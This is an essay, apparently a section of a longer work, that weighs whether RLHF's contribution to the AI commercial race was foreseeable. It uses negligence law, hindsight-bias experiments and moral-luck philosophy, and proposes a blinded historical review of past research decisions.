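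Competitors had about ten months to act on this before ChatGPT. Anthropic and DeepMind built chatbots with RLHF, but neither sold one. Meta released BlenderBot 3, a free public chatbot trained differently, in August 2022, and it did not start a race. Even OpenAI, which had the best information, waited until the end of November to release a free public chatbot.

Large companies with a lot of money at stake had seen the InstructGPT results and did not hurry to build a rival. This is good evidence that a mass-market success was not obvious even in 2022. It would be unreasonable to expect Christiano to have predicted in 2017 what those companies failed to predict with five more years of evidence.

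A more modest prediction, that RLHF would make language models easier to sell, was much easier to make by the spring of 2022, when OpenAI was already acting on it. A researcher who joined an RLHF project then could not reasonably have assumed that the work had no commercial value. The evidence was much weaker for someone deciding whether to join one in 2019, when RLHF still did poorly at summarising.

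### Where the comparison with patents breaks down

Patent courts can treat competitors' failure to make a valuable invention as evidence that it was hard to see, because competitors usually want to make money and lose sales if they overlook it. In AI safety, some people, such as Janus and Kulveit's group, kept quiet about ideas because they could see how useful the ideas were. A patent court that saw only their silence might conclude that nobody had thought of the ideas.

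A patent case also usually depends on a single date, while people made decisions about RLHF over more than five years. Treating those decisions as one event makes it easy to judge the earlier ones by evidence that came later.

Patent courts also judge the obviousness of an invention rather than of its consequences. For RLHF, the same facts can support the developers' defense on one of these questions and weaken it on the other. If other companies ignored RLHF because they saw no value in it, its commercial effects were hard to foresee, but those companies were also unlikely to develop it soon, so the safety researchers probably made more difference. A defender who says both that anyone would have built RLHF and that nobody could have known it would sell has to explain why companies would have built something they didn't expect to sell. Christiano's explanation, that its value became clear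 as models improved, is plausible. But it implies that someone who expected models to improve quickly, as he did, had more reason than most to expect RLHF to become valuable.

Finally, obviousness is a much higher standard than foreseeability. Mandel's jurors had to decide whether a skilled person would have found the solution obvious. A researcher can have good reason to guard against a consequence that is far from obvious, if it is likely and harmful enough.

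## What a fair standard of foreseeability would ask of researchers

Negligence law requires people to take reasonable care to avoid harms they could have foreseen, even if those harms were not obvious or were fairly unlikely. No court would let anyone sue over a faster AI race, but judges have had to decide what careful people should have expected in many other situations, and some of their rules are useful here.

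### The reasonable person and the kind of harm

Courts compare a defendant with a reasonable person in the same position, who knows what the defendant knew or ought to have known at the time. Someone who did their honest best may still fall short of this standard. In the English case *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), a man ignored warnings that his haystack might catch fire. When it did, the fire destroyed his neighbour's cottages. He argued that he had followed his own best judgment, but the court held him to the judgment of a prudent person.

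Expertise raises the standard, so a court compares a surgeon with other competent surgeons. The developers of RLHF had thought about the dangers of AI far more than most machine learning researchers and knew the argument that safety research might speed up AI, so it is fair to expect them to have considered it. But they had no special knowledge of what the public would buy. On that question, it is fair to compare them with other machine learning researchers, most of whom thought in 2017 that RLHF was impractical.

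A defendant can be liable without having foreseen exactly how the harm would happen. In 1958, Post Office workers in Edinburgh went for a tea break and left an open manhole surrounded by paraffin lamps. Two boys took a lamp to the hole, it fell in, and an explosion badly burned one of them. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), the House of Lords decided that it was enough for liability that a lamp could foreseeably burn a child, even though the explosion was unforeseeable.

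The claim fails if the kind of harm was unforeseeable, and whether a court finds it foreseeable can depend on the evidence. In 1951 oil leaked from a ship called the *Wagon Mound* into Sydney Harbour, caught fire, and damaged a wharf and two other ships. When the wharf's owners sued, the judges found that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water. The owners of the damaged ships also sued and produced better evidence, and in 1966 the same court found that a competent engineer would have seen a small but real risk. That was enough to make the operators liable, because stopping the leak would have cost nothing.

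The harm also has to be the kind whose risk made the behaviour careless. Handing a child a loaded gun is careless because the child might shoot somebody. If the child drops the gun and breaks a friend's toe, that is a different harm. The commenter who objected in August 2022 that RLHF would select for deceptive models gave a reason to call the work careless. But the race that followed was not the harm he had warned about, so it doesn't prove him right.

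### What a precaution is worth

Some harms are foreseeable but not worth preventing. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, describe the best-known test for this, which the American judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. A defendant is negligent for leaving out a precaution if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the injury and L the size of the loss. If a $1 million accident has a 5% chance of happening, the expected loss is $50,000, and a reasonable person would pay $40,000 to prevent it but not $60,000.

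This assumes that the precaution removes the whole risk. Hastie and Viscusi (1998), in *What Juries Can't Do Well*, give a more careful version, which compares the burden with the amount by which the precaution would have reduced the probability, multiplied by the loss:

B < (P without the precaution − P with it) × L

Suppose the chance of a dangerous race was 55% if a researcher worked on RLHF and 50% if they refused. The researcher should weigh the 5 percentage points that refusing would have removed. A critic who weighs the whole 55% blames the researcher for 50 points of risk that existed anyway.

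### What mock juries do with the formula

Kamin and Rachlinski had 76 Stanford undergraduates apply Hand's test to a drawbridge. An operator to watch the bridge in winter would cost the city $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1 million of damage, so the precaution was worth taking if the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%. Everyone heard a recording of about 30 minutes, and the same six witnesses gave almost identical evidence in all versions of the recording. The river had reached dangerous levels in five of the past 60 years but had never risen as high as the bridge.

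Twenty-five students heard the evidence as a planning hearing, and six of them (24%) would have hired the operator. Another 26 heard it as a trial held after a barge had jammed under the bridge and the river had flooded a bakery. Fifteen of them (58%) found the city liable for not hiring one. The remaining 25 also heard it as a trial, but the judge warned them about hindsight and asked them to think of ways events could have turned out differently. Fourteen of them (56%) still found the city liable.

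A small change in belief can reverse a verdict when there is a strict threshold. Suppose a student reads the evidence and finds a 4% and a 14% yearly risk equally plausible. Her average is 9%, so she would not hire the operator. A flood in the bridge's first winter gives her good reason to favour the higher figure, which raises her average to about 12%, so she would find the city liable. Legitimate learning from the flood could therefore explain some of the difference between 24% and 57%, the figure for the two trial groups together.

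Some students may also have decided about liability first and then picked a probability to match, as Kamin and Rachlinski concede. Fourteen of the 76 gave exactly 5%, which is below the threshold, and 11 gave exactly 15%, which is above it. Among students who thought the city should have acted, the average estimate was 16% before the flood and 18% after it, not a significant difference. Critics and defenders of RLHF can also pick a number to fit their verdict, so the probability they state for a race may be less informative than their reasons for it.

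It may have been the students who heard no outcome who misjudged the risk, since people may underestimate dangers that have never materialised. Peters (1999), in *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability*, notes that researchers had not tested which estimates were more accurate. But he observes that even if hindsight gives the better estimate, using it would hold defendants to a standard that would not have seemed appropriate to a reasonable person in their position.

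The derailment study that Hedden discusses is larger but harder to interpret. Hastie, Schkade and Payne (1999), in *Juror Judgments in Civil Cases*, showed a video about a railway to people eligible for jury service. A third of them decided, before any accident, whether the railway should obey an order to stop using a dangerous section of track. The rest learned that a train had derailed there and decided whether the railway should pay punitive damages, which punish a defendant for recklessness or malice. Hastie and Viscusi report that 33% decided against the railway before the accident and 67% after it. Whether people heard that the accident had caused $240,000 or $24 million of damage made no difference to their verdicts.

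Hastie and Viscusi gave a version of the case to 95 judges. Only 15% decided against the railway beforehand and 25% afterwards. The difference was not statistically significant, but the judges' estimates of the probability of a serious accident did rise significantly.

Lempert (1999), in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damage Awards*, argues that the study cannot establish hindsight bias because the two groups received different facts. The group judging before the accident read that derailments usually do little damage and that a train often has just one tank car of detergent among a hundred or so cars. The group judging afterwards read neither statement, and also learned that the railway had already been found negligent. Viscusi and Hastie (2002), in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damages Awards*, called Lempert's account of their research "confusing and incorrect", but the differences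 Lempert quotes from the study's materials are large enough to explain at least part of the result.

Lempert also found that half the participants had answered as jurors and half as ordinary citizens giving an opinion. The share against the railway rose from 37% to 59% among the jurors and from 29% to 75% among the citizens. He cautiously suggests that thinking about a problem as a juror may curb hindsight bias. People who give their opinion of RLHF online are more like the citizens, so if he is right, they may be more prone to the bias than jurors would be.

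Lempert points out that people who decided before the accident gave their own view of the danger, while those who decided afterwards had to say what an expert railway company should have foreseen. Likewise, whether a critic would have guessed an outcome does not show whether a specialist at OpenAI could or should have guessed it.

LaBine and LaBine (1996), in *Determinations of Negligence and the Hindsight Bias*, tested whether hindsight bias affects judgments about a duty that depends on foreseeing what someone else will do. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that therapists who judge a patient dangerous must take steps to protect possible victims. LaBine and LaBine gave 297 members of the public descriptions of such patients. People told that the patient had become violent rated the violence as more foreseeable and the therapist's actions as less reasonable than people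 told that he had not, or told no outcome. They were also more likely to find the therapist negligent.

Peters recounts a real case, which the LaBines use as an example, in which a psychiatric patient killed his mother when she tried to stop him firing a shotgun. The only sign that she was in danger was a note from an emergency room visit two years earlier that he "keeps threatening his mother for money". The court decided that she was a foreseeable victim. It is similarly easy to read too much into Christiano's August 2022 remark about products and hype.

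The experiments may overstate how much hindsight bias affects real courts. Peters lists several ways courts differ, including higher stakes, fuller evidence, deliberation among jurors, and lawyers who can argue against hindsight. People arguing about RLHF have some of these advantages, since the researchers can reply, but no judge makes them settle on a standard before they start.

### Recklessness and ignorance in science

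In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), the philosopher Heather Douglas argues that scientists have the same general duty as everyone else not to be reckless or negligent about the foreseeable consequences of their work. She rejects the view, held by some scientists, that their job is to find things out and that other people are responsible for what happens next. Someone is reckless if they knowingly take an unreasonable risk, and negligent if they fail to notice one they should have noticed.

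Critics of RLHF often treat recklessness and negligence as one accusation. A researcher who had considered the risk of a race and carried on might be reckless, if the risk was unreasonable, while one who had never considered it might be negligent. The jury instruction that Hastie and Viscusi used treats recklessness as more serious because it requires a conscious choice and a gross departure from ordinary care. Evidence that Christiano discussed the commercial effects of RLHF before ChatGPT would therefore help him against a charge of negligence, but would expose him to a charge of recklessness if his reasons for continuing were poor.

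Douglas allows scientists to hand the responsibility to someone else, such as an oversight board, but only if the other party actually takes it on, and the scientists then lose some of their freedom to decide what to do. This condition applies to Christiano's distinction between inventing RLHF and launching ChatGPT. OpenAI's leaders decided to launch and could have delayed without losing much. But researchers can rely on that division of labour only if they had good reason to expect the leaders to weigh the danger of a race. Some of the researchers knew those leaders well enough to form a view.

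In *The Responsible Scientist* (2008), John Forge argues that scientists are responsible for what they intend, what they foresee, and some outcomes that they did not foresee but should have. He has also argued that ignorance is no excuse if the scientist ought to have known a general norm that would have prompted the right question. AI safety researchers had such a norm, because the plan to advance alignment faster than capabilities made sense only if people checked how their projects affected capabilities. On Forge's view, they would have to answer for the race if a proper check would have revealed it, though they might still be able to justify their work.

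It matters, then, why somebody didn't know. Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) describes a doctor who damages a premature baby's sight by giving it too much oxygen. He means well, but he has not read the medical journals that would have warned him. Smith traces his fault to an earlier "benighting act", his failure to keep up with his reading, which left him ignorant when he treated the baby.

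Her account gives a more precise test for RLHF than asking whether researchers "should have known". A critic has to identify the earlier failure, such as never asking a colleague in product development whether customers would want the method, and show that asking would have helped. In 2017 OpenAI had no language model to sell, so even a diligent researcher would probably have learned very little. By the end of 2020 the company had paying customers, and a researcher might have learned a lot from a few conversations.

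A fair standard should include what a reasonable inquiry would have found, because people who are responsible only for what they knew have a reason not to inquire. Lempert makes this point about companies, which might gather less information about risks if courts judged them only by what they knew beforehand. It applies equally to a laboratory that never asks how its safety research will affect its products.

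### What the L'Aquila court punished

The Italian earthquake trial, which Bernstein and colleagues present as a case of hindsight bias, shows why it matters to identify the right failure. The defendants were six scientists and engineers and one government official, Bernardo De Bernardinis. They met in L'Aquila on March 31, 2009, after months of small tremors and six days before the earthquake.

The charge was manslaughter through negligence. The trial judge faulted the group for assessing the risk superficially and giving the public misleading reassurance, and wrote that he was not punishing anyone for failing to predict an earthquake. Many residents traditionally slept outdoors after a tremor, and relatives of the dead testified that the reassurance had persuaded people to stay inside. De Bernardinis had told a television interviewer that the tremors were a good sign because they released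 energy. Seismologists already knew this was wrong, so a critic could have faulted the claim before the earthquake happened.

In 2014 an appeals court acquitted the scientists but only reduced De Bernardinis's sentence, to a suspended two years. Italy's highest court upheld both decisions a year later. The final result fits a sensible standard, since the courts held De Bernardinis responsible for his reassuring statement without making the scientists answer for an earthquake that nobody could predict.

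Applying the same approach to RLHF would mean looking at what each person working on it did and said. A researcher who said in 2017 that nobody could tell whether the method would ever be useful would have been right. A researcher who told colleagues in spring 2022 that it had no commercial value would have been wrong on the evidence then available, whether or not a race followed.

### Whether luck should affect blame

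Smith's doctor would have been just as careless if he had never treated a premature baby, but he would not have blinded anyone. Most people would blame him less in that case, although the difference was outside his control. The philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel named this problem "moral luck" in two papers from 1976.

Nagel's example is a lorry driver who neglects to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and he can't stop in time, he will blame himself for the death, but if no child appears, he has only minor carelessness to regret. Nagel found it plausible that we should judge people only for what they control, but saw that applying this consistently would rule out most of our ordinary judgments. He did not think the problem had a satisfactory solution.

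Someone who accepts moral luck can say that the race rightly adds to the blame for RLHF. Critics accused of outcome bias can then reply that they counted the results deliberately, because they believe results affect blame. But in Nagel's example, bad luck adds to the blame of a driver who was already careless. A driver whose brakes were in good order is not to blame for an unavoidable accident, so a critic still has to show that the researchers were careless.

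Williams also considered that blameless driver, and thought the driver would and should feel something that a bystander would not, which he called "agent-regret". Agent-regret may describe some RLHF developers better than guilt or innocence does. In his later footnote, Christiano accepts that his part in accelerating AI mattered, which is compatible with thinking that he made the right decision.

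Williams also imagined a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who abandons his family to paint in the tropics. He suggested that only success could justify the choice, and that the painter could not know beforehand whether he would succeed. Some alignment researchers may see their work as a similar gamble that will be justified if their methods keep powerful AI under control. The comparison should worry them, since other people would suffer most of the harm if the gamble fails.

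Hindsight bias could be why we blame the unlucky driver more. *Dissolving the Puzzle of Resultant Moral Luck* considers the possibility that hearing about the death makes the accident seem likely, so the driver no longer seems to have been unlucky and appears more blameworthy. This probably accounts for some of the difference, but it can't account for all of it, because Baron and Hershey found that results affected people's ratings even when everyone knew the exact odds.

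The dispute over moral luck is therefore partly about values, so better evidence about 2017 will not settle it. But people on either side can agree about what a decision-maker should have done at the time, because no one can base a decision on luck that hasn't happened yet.

### Three descriptions of the same consequence

Whether the consequences of RLHF were foreseeable depends heavily on how someone describes them. "AI products became more useful", "a sudden commercial race began" and "this race began at the end of November 2022" can all refer to the same events. Suppose a researcher in 2020 thought RLHF had an 80% chance of making products more useful, a 25% chance of contributing to a sudden race if it did, and, if such a race began, a 3% chance that it would begin in any particular month. The researcher would then have given the three descriptions probabilities of 80%, 20% and 0.6%.

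An outcome seems easier to foresee when it is described broadly, so a critic can choose a broad description and a defender a narrow one. Both sides sometimes switch descriptions partway through the argument. A critic might show that more useful products were foreseeable, then blame researchers for the whole AI race. A defender might show that nobody predicted ChatGPT's success, then conclude that nobody could have foreseen commercial harm.

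How a harm is described can also affect the bias. Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan gave a criminal case to 84 German judges and told some of them what harm had followed. According to Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*, the judges who knew the outcome rated that specific harm as more foreseeable than the others did and were more likely to find negligence. The two groups did not differ significantly when asked whether "a general harm" had been foreseeable. The researchers suspected that judges who knew the outcome had it in mind when they answered the general question, while the others had to guess what "a general harm" meant, so the result doesn't prove that broad descriptions remove the bias.

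The rule from *Hughes* suggests choosing a description of the harm that would have mattered to what a careful researcher did. The boy's injury counted as a burn because the reasonable precaution, guarding the lamps, was the same whether or not there was an explosion. Knowing the month in which a race would start would hardly have changed what a careful researcher did in 2017 or 2020, so it is unfair to require critics to show that the month was foreseeable. "More useful products" is too broad, because almost any successful AI research makes products more useful and nobody could act on a warning that applies to everything. The middle description is the fairest. A researcher who saw a real chance that RLHF would make language models much easier to sell, and that developers would then compete harder and take less care, would have had a reason to act differently.

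| Decision | More useful products | A sudden commercial race | This race, in this month |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF for simulated robots, 2017 | Foreseeable in general terms | Remote | Unforeseeable |
| RLHF for summaries, 2020 | Likely | A real possibility | Unforeseeable |
| More RLHF after InstructGPT, 2022 | Already happening | A stronger possibility | Unforeseeable |
| Publishing constitutional AI, December 2022 | Already happening | Visible as a risk | Perhaps already under way |

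### What each date required

In 2017 a careful researcher could have seen that RLHF, a method for teaching machines tasks that are hard to specify, would be useful if it worked. They could also have seen that a race between AI developers would be dangerous. OpenAI expressed concern about such a race in its charter, published the following April. But to connect the two, the researcher would have had to guess, among other things, that language models would improve enormously, that RLHF would work on them, and that the public would want to talk to the result. The developers of RLHF had some reason to believe the first two, as they planned to apply it to language models in 2018. They had very little evidence for the third. A researcher could reasonably have thought about the danger for an afternoon, written down what would change their mind, and continued the work.

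By September 2020, when "Learning to summarize from human feedback" appeared, researchers knew much more. OpenAI had taken $1 billion from Microsoft the year before and had begun selling access to GPT-3 in June. The paper's model wrote summaries that people often preferred to human ones. A reasonable person on the team should have expected the company to try the method on its products, and some members of the team soon did so themselves. Those members intended the commercial use, so they can't treat it as somebody else's unforeseeable choice. It was still uncertain whether products would lead to a sudden race, but the possibility had become worth discussing before publication, and again before anyone joined the product work.

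After January 2022, nobody working on RLHF at OpenAI could plausibly have been unaware of its commercial value. From then on the fair charge is recklessness, which depends on how large the risk of a race was and what researchers gained by accepting it. Even the companies with the most to gain did not expect a mass-market success, so a researcher could reasonably have thought a race within the year unlikely, though it would have been much harder to justify not considering the possibility at all.

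Constitutional AI involved at least two decisions, whether to do the research and whether to publish it. Anthropic's researchers did the work before ChatGPT's launch, when they knew about InstructGPT and could see that a less evasive assistant would be a better product. They published it about two weeks after the launch, when ChatGPT already had more than a million users. By then, a reasonable person would have noticed that the method might help other companies build competing chatbots quickly. That possibility was serious enough to justify considering a delay, even though nobody yet knew how large the race would become.

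### What else they could have done

Foreseeing a danger creates a duty only if there was something useful to do about it. The team had less drastic options than abandoning RLHF, though critics often write as if that were the only alternative. Abandoning it would have held back alignment research if Christiano was right that harder alignment methods needed it. The team could instead have stayed with small models for longer, delayed a paper as OpenAI delayed the scaling laws paper, or left unpublished the details that made the method "production-ready". Researchers could also have asked the company, before helping to build its products, to commit to how it would release them.

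Some of these precautions would have achieved little. Delaying the 2020 paper would not have stopped OpenAI, which later launched ChatGPT, from using the method itself. Keeping the work out of OpenAI's products would have addressed the danger more directly, but junior researchers could not have insisted on that alone. Senior researchers had more influence, so a fair standard would expect more of them. Delaying constitutional AI by a few months would have hurt Anthropic very little, but it would have kept a way of making models less harmful from everyone else.

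Expected benefits have to count, because giving them up is part of the burden, B, in Hand's formula. The formula is hard to apply when the burden is money and the possible loss is a catastrophe, since even a tiny probability can then outweigh almost any cost. But the main benefit safety researchers hoped for was also a lower chance of catastrophe, so the burden and the possible loss can be measured in the same unit. If an extra year to prepare would reduce that chance by 2 percentage points, a project expected to bring powerful AI forward by four weeks would raise it by about 0.15 points, and would be worth doing only if its contribution to alignment was expected to lower it by more. A project expected to bring powerful AI forward by six months would have to lower it by more than 1 point.

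Researchers should be judged on the benefits they could reasonably have expected. Christiano underestimated how large a model would have to be for debate to work, but neither that mistake nor ChatGPT's success makes the original decision careless. By 2022, though, researchers had tried some of the follow-up methods on GPT-3 with disappointing results, so anyone still relying on the old estimate should have revised it.

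Informed people disagreed sharply about whether training on human judgments could ever help with very powerful AI. English courts have faced similar disagreements among doctors, and under *Bolam* (1957) a doctor is not negligent for following a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts, even if other doctors reject it. The early work on RLHF looks acceptable by that test, because many serious alignment researchers supported it for reasons they could explain.

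In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios and missed the weather forecasts. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but Judge Learned Hand ruled that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. Likewise, if by 2020 hardly anyone in AI safety was checking what their research would do for products, researchers can't defend themselves by saying their colleagues didn't check either.

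## Ways to review past research decisions with less distortion

Anyone who applies such a standard to RLHF has to estimate how likely a race looked in 2017 or 2020 while already knowing that one followed. The easiest remedy is to warn people about hindsight bias, but warnings did little to reduce it in the drawbridge and patent experiments. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* suggests that having people reconstruct how things looked at the time might help.

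### Warnings

Some more specific warnings have worked better. Wittlin describes a mock trial in which Stallard and Worthington asked people whether a board's decision had been negligent. Of those who heard no outcome, 29% said yes, compared with 57% of those who knew it had turned out badly. In a third group, the defence lawyer urged jurors not to second-guess the board like football fans the morning after a match, and 37% said yes. The lawyer's speech closed about 70% of the gap between the first two groups.

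In another experiment, mock jurors judged an auditor. A short definition of hindsight bias had no effect, but a longer warning did, perhaps because it listed things the auditor could not have known and explained that it would be unfair to use them. The bias also almost vanished when the researchers told jurors that a negligent auditor might be fined or expelled from the profession. That may have made the jurors more careful or more lenient, which are hard to tell apart when both lead to milder verdicts.

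Michael Conklin thinks most warnings about hindsight bias fail because they come too late. In *I knew it all along*, a 2022 law article, he gave each of 132 people one of two short cases. In one, a student in a mask jumped out with a fake gun to scare his roommate, and the roommate's grandfather had a heart attack. Half the participants read a warning about hindsight bias before they learned any facts. The warned participants put the chance that the defendant's behaviour would lead to injury at 41.9% on average, compared with 56.0% for the others. But Conklin had no group that judged the cases without knowing about the injury, so the warned participants may have corrected too little or too much.

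Nestler, Oeberst and Meuer (2021), in *Debiasing media articles*, had 164 people write an article about a dam from newspaper reports, and told some of them that the dam had collapsed. Advice on avoiding hindsight bias worked when the writers received it before they started, but had no effect when it was used to prompt a revision of a finished article. Someone planning a history of RLHF should therefore take precautions before writing the first draft.

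More general training may not help. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* (2026), about 400 people recalled how confident they had been before a task, and their memories shifted towards how well they had actually done. Training people to judge their own performance made no significant difference to this shift.

### Imagining other outcomes

The best-known remedy is to ask people how things could have turned out differently. In 1977, Slovic and Fischhoff asked people who knew the result of a scientific experiment to explain how it could have had the opposite result. This reduced the bias but did not remove it. Arkes and colleagues (1988) asked people judging a medical diagnosis to write down one piece of evidence for each possibility. Their paper is titled *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias*, but later researchers describe the effect as a reduction. Conklin cites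 a study of practising state judges in which the method made no difference.

Listing other possible outcomes can also backfire, as Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker found in *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002). They gave students Fischhoff's story about the British and the Gurkhas. Students who heard no ending gave each side about a 48% chance of winning. Those who heard who had won, and tried to ignore it, gave the winner 58%. A third group first listed two ways the other side could have won, and gave the winner 54%, which was not significantly different from either figure. A fourth group, asked for ten ways, listed fewer than nine on average, found the task hard, and gave the winner 68%. They seem to have taken the difficulty as a sign that there were few other ways the story could have ended.

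A follow-up, *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, found the same effect when people listed 12 ways that a football game or the 2000 US presidential election could have gone differently. The effect disappeared when people attributed the difficulty of listing alternatives to their own lack of knowledge. This is worth telling outsiders who review AI research, since they may run out of alternatives because they don't know the field.

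The alternatives don't have to be the exact opposite of what happened. Hirt and Markman (1995) argue in *Multiple Explanation* that considering any plausible alternative leads people to think of others. For RLHF, one alternative is that businesses bought better language models but the public took no interest. Another is that a rival started the race with a chatbot trained only on sample conversations. The second is useful because it separates whether a race was likely from whether RLHF would cause it.

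The most relevant recent test was inconclusive. In *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (2023), Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues asked 112 online workers and 166 psychology students about four published studies and found little hindsight bias. All participants had to explain how each study could have come out differently, and the researchers suspect that this reduced their bias. But there was no comparison group that skipped this step, so participants may have had little bias to begin with.

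### Hiding the outcome

If reviewers can't ignore an outcome, it may be better not to tell them what it was. In June 2023, 62 doctors who supervise trainee GPs at a Dutch medical centre scored the trainees' decisions in six ambiguous cases. Each case had two versions that differed only in the last sentence, which said whether the patient did well. *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation* reports an average score of 6.26 out of 10 after a good outcome and 5.25 after a bad one, on a scale where 5 is a fail.

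Hiding the outcome from the reviewer is not enough if the person who prepares the evidence knows the outcome. *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* gives the example of a committee that decides whether a patient in a drug trial suffered a side effect. The committee does not know which treatment the patient received, but the researcher who summarised the case does, and may have emphasised or downplayed some details. Similarly, somebody who knows about ChatGPT could assemble a file of genuine documents from 2020 that all point towards it.

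Courts can hide part of the outcome by splitting a trial, so that jurors decide whether the defendant was negligent before they hear how badly the plaintiff was hurt. Wittlin cites an experiment in which jurors who heard nothing about the injuries judged the same conduct less negligent. In real trials in northern Illinois, defendants won about a third of ordinary trials and more than half of split ones. But the split cases may have differed from the ordinary ones in other ways, and a higher success rate for defendants doesn't show that the verdicts were more accurate. Conklin calls the research mixed and points out that jurors can guess that somebody was hurt, especially if the plaintiff is in a wheelchair.

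### When hiding the outcome is worth the cost

As Hedden warns, hiding the outcome also hides evidence. Wittlin addresses this by comparing the mistakes jurors would make with and without the evidence. Reviewers could make the same comparison for RLHF.

The reviewer in the earlier example, without knowing the outcome, puts the chance of a mass-market product, as it looked in 2020, at 30%. If learning the outcome doubles her odds, as in Fischhoff's first experiment, her estimate rises to 46%. How far each figure is from the best estimate depends on how unsure she is about what the evidence supported.

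| Readings still open, equally likely | Best estimate using the outcome | Error if the outcome is hidden | Error if she knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or 50% | 43.3% | 13.3 points too low | 2.8 points too high |
| 20% or 40% | 33.3% | 3.3 points too low | 12.8 points too high |
| 25% or 35% | 30.8% | 0.8 points too low | 15.3 points too high |

The errors are equal when the two readings are about 14% and 46%. Hiding the outcome does more good than harm only if the documents leave less doubt than that. The calculation assumes that her odds would double however clear the documents were, which may be too pessimistic about people working from good records.

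Hiding the outcome loses no useful information when the question is whether a risk of a known size was worth taking. When estimating a probability, a reviewer can avoid most of the loss by giving one estimate before learning the outcome and another afterwards, and publishing both. Readers can then see how much the estimate changed and ask whether the uncertainty in the documents justified the change.

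### A review of RLHF

Such a review should examine one decision at a time. The decision to publish the 2020 study of summaries is a good candidate because the evidence about commercial value was already substantial but still ambiguous.

The organisers would first collect documents dated before the end of August 2020. These would include a draft of the study, the earlier RLHF papers, OpenAI's charter, its announcement of paid access to GPT-3, and any internal messages the company would release. The organisers would exclude Christiano's and Habryka's later recollections, except as clues to where older documents might be. To avoid picking only the documents that now look prophetic, they could set a rule in advance, such as taking every paper the study cites and every forum post from the previous year that mentions one of the methods under review. They should also remove later comments and vote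 counts from the posts, since these can reveal which posts turned out to matter.

The file would cover four safety methods: RLHF, debate, iterated amplification, and training on deliberately difficult examples. Each method would have a neutral label and a description of about the same length, with nothing about what happened to the method later.

Almost everyone who understands these methods knows what RLHF led to. But many engineers and scientists in other fields have used ChatGPT without knowing how OpenAI trained it. The organisers could recruit them as reviewers and ask at the end whether they had recognised any of the methods, and which one they thought became part of a famous product. If reviewers who recognised nothing chose RLHF much more often than the 25% expected from guessing, that would be evidence that the signs were visible in 2020.

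Reviewers would first write down two ways that events could unfold. They would then estimate the chance that developers would start competing much harder and less carefully within three years if the team published its work on the method, and the chance if it held back. They would rate the decision to publish last. Separating the estimates from this rating shows whether someone who condemns the decision thinks the risk was high or thinks that even a low risk was unacceptable.

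Some reviewers would also read an ending that describes what happened to each method. Hadjioannou, Lewis and colleagues (2022) used a similar design in *A Qualitative Study Exploring the Role of Hindsight Bias*, where they gave groups of doctors a real psychiatric case with one of three endings: a suicide, a homicide, or no incident. For the AI methods, one ending could be a commercial race and the other limited use as a research tool. Each of these reviewers would get the race ending for two methods and the research-tool ending for the other two, and would learn afterwards that some endings were false.

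| Reviewers | What they receive | What they rate |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders, no ending | The file | Probability and decision |
| Outsiders, with endings | The file and an ending for each method | Probability and decision |
| Outsiders, risk given | The file, a stated probability and an ending | Decision only |
| AI specialists | The file, and their own knowledge of what happened | Probability and decision |

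Comparing the first two groups shows how much being told an outcome changes people's estimates. The third group measures outcome bias, because everyone in it has the same figure for the risk. A simple comparison needs about 100 people per group to detect an effect as large as the one FORRT lists for judgments of scientific results (d = 0.40). It would be fairly easy to find that many outsiders, but not that many specialists.

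Suppose outsiders gave RLHF a 20% chance of leading to a race when they weren't told the outcome, and 33% when they were told that it had led to one. Knowing the outcome would have doubled their odds, from 1:4 to 1:2. If specialists who knew the outcome said 50%, and this knowledge had doubled their odds too, they would have said 33% without it. But part of the doubling could be legitimate learning, so a fair estimate might lie somewhere between 33% and 50%.

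The organisers could check the final report for the warning signs of hindsight bias listed in *BAIT* (2026), which tests whether language models can find wording in news articles that biases readers. The signs include the phrase "they should have known" and quoting early warnings while leaving out the uncertainty of the time. *BAIT* does not count an article as biased if it describes that uncertainty and then says the critics proved right. However, an author could easily pass this check by deleting the suspicious phrases and keeping an unfair conclusion.

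### What the review could not settle

Even a well-run review would leave a gap between the outsiders and the specialists that nobody could fully explain. In the example, specialists still gave 33% after the correction, compared with the outsiders' 20%. The specialists might have understood the documents better, or four years of living with the race might have affected them more than one sentence affected the outsiders. The organisers could test specialists on an obscure safety method whose fate they didn't know, but that would not reproduce living through the race.

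The outsiders' 20% could also be wrong. Their estimate would be free of hindsight, but they could still misjudge the risk, and four methods are far too few to show whether their estimates are generally accurate. The reviewers also couldn't consider what OpenAI's staff said to each other and never wrote down.

The review would also not show how much RLHF contributed to the race. Two reviewers who agreed on every probability could still disagree about the decision if one cared more about a small chance of catastrophe.

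### Predictions written in advance

Researchers can make their decisions easier to review later by writing down what they expect at the time. Munnich and Ranney cite evidence that considering alternative outcomes helps especially when people do it before they learn the real one. Roese and Vohs write that people who thought more thoroughly about an answer when they gave it remember it better and show less hindsight bias. A useful record would therefore include reasons as well as probabilities. For example, a team about to publish a new safety method might estimate a 15% chance that a competitor will sell a product based on the method within two years, explain why, and say what evidence would make the team delay its next paper.

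A record of predictions can't stop people from judging a reasonable 15% risk more harshly because the bad outcome happened. It could also make researchers more guarded if they expect critics to use it against them. A team that keeps its own record can later publish only the predictions that came true, so it should make predictions for every project and give a dated copy to someone outside the company.
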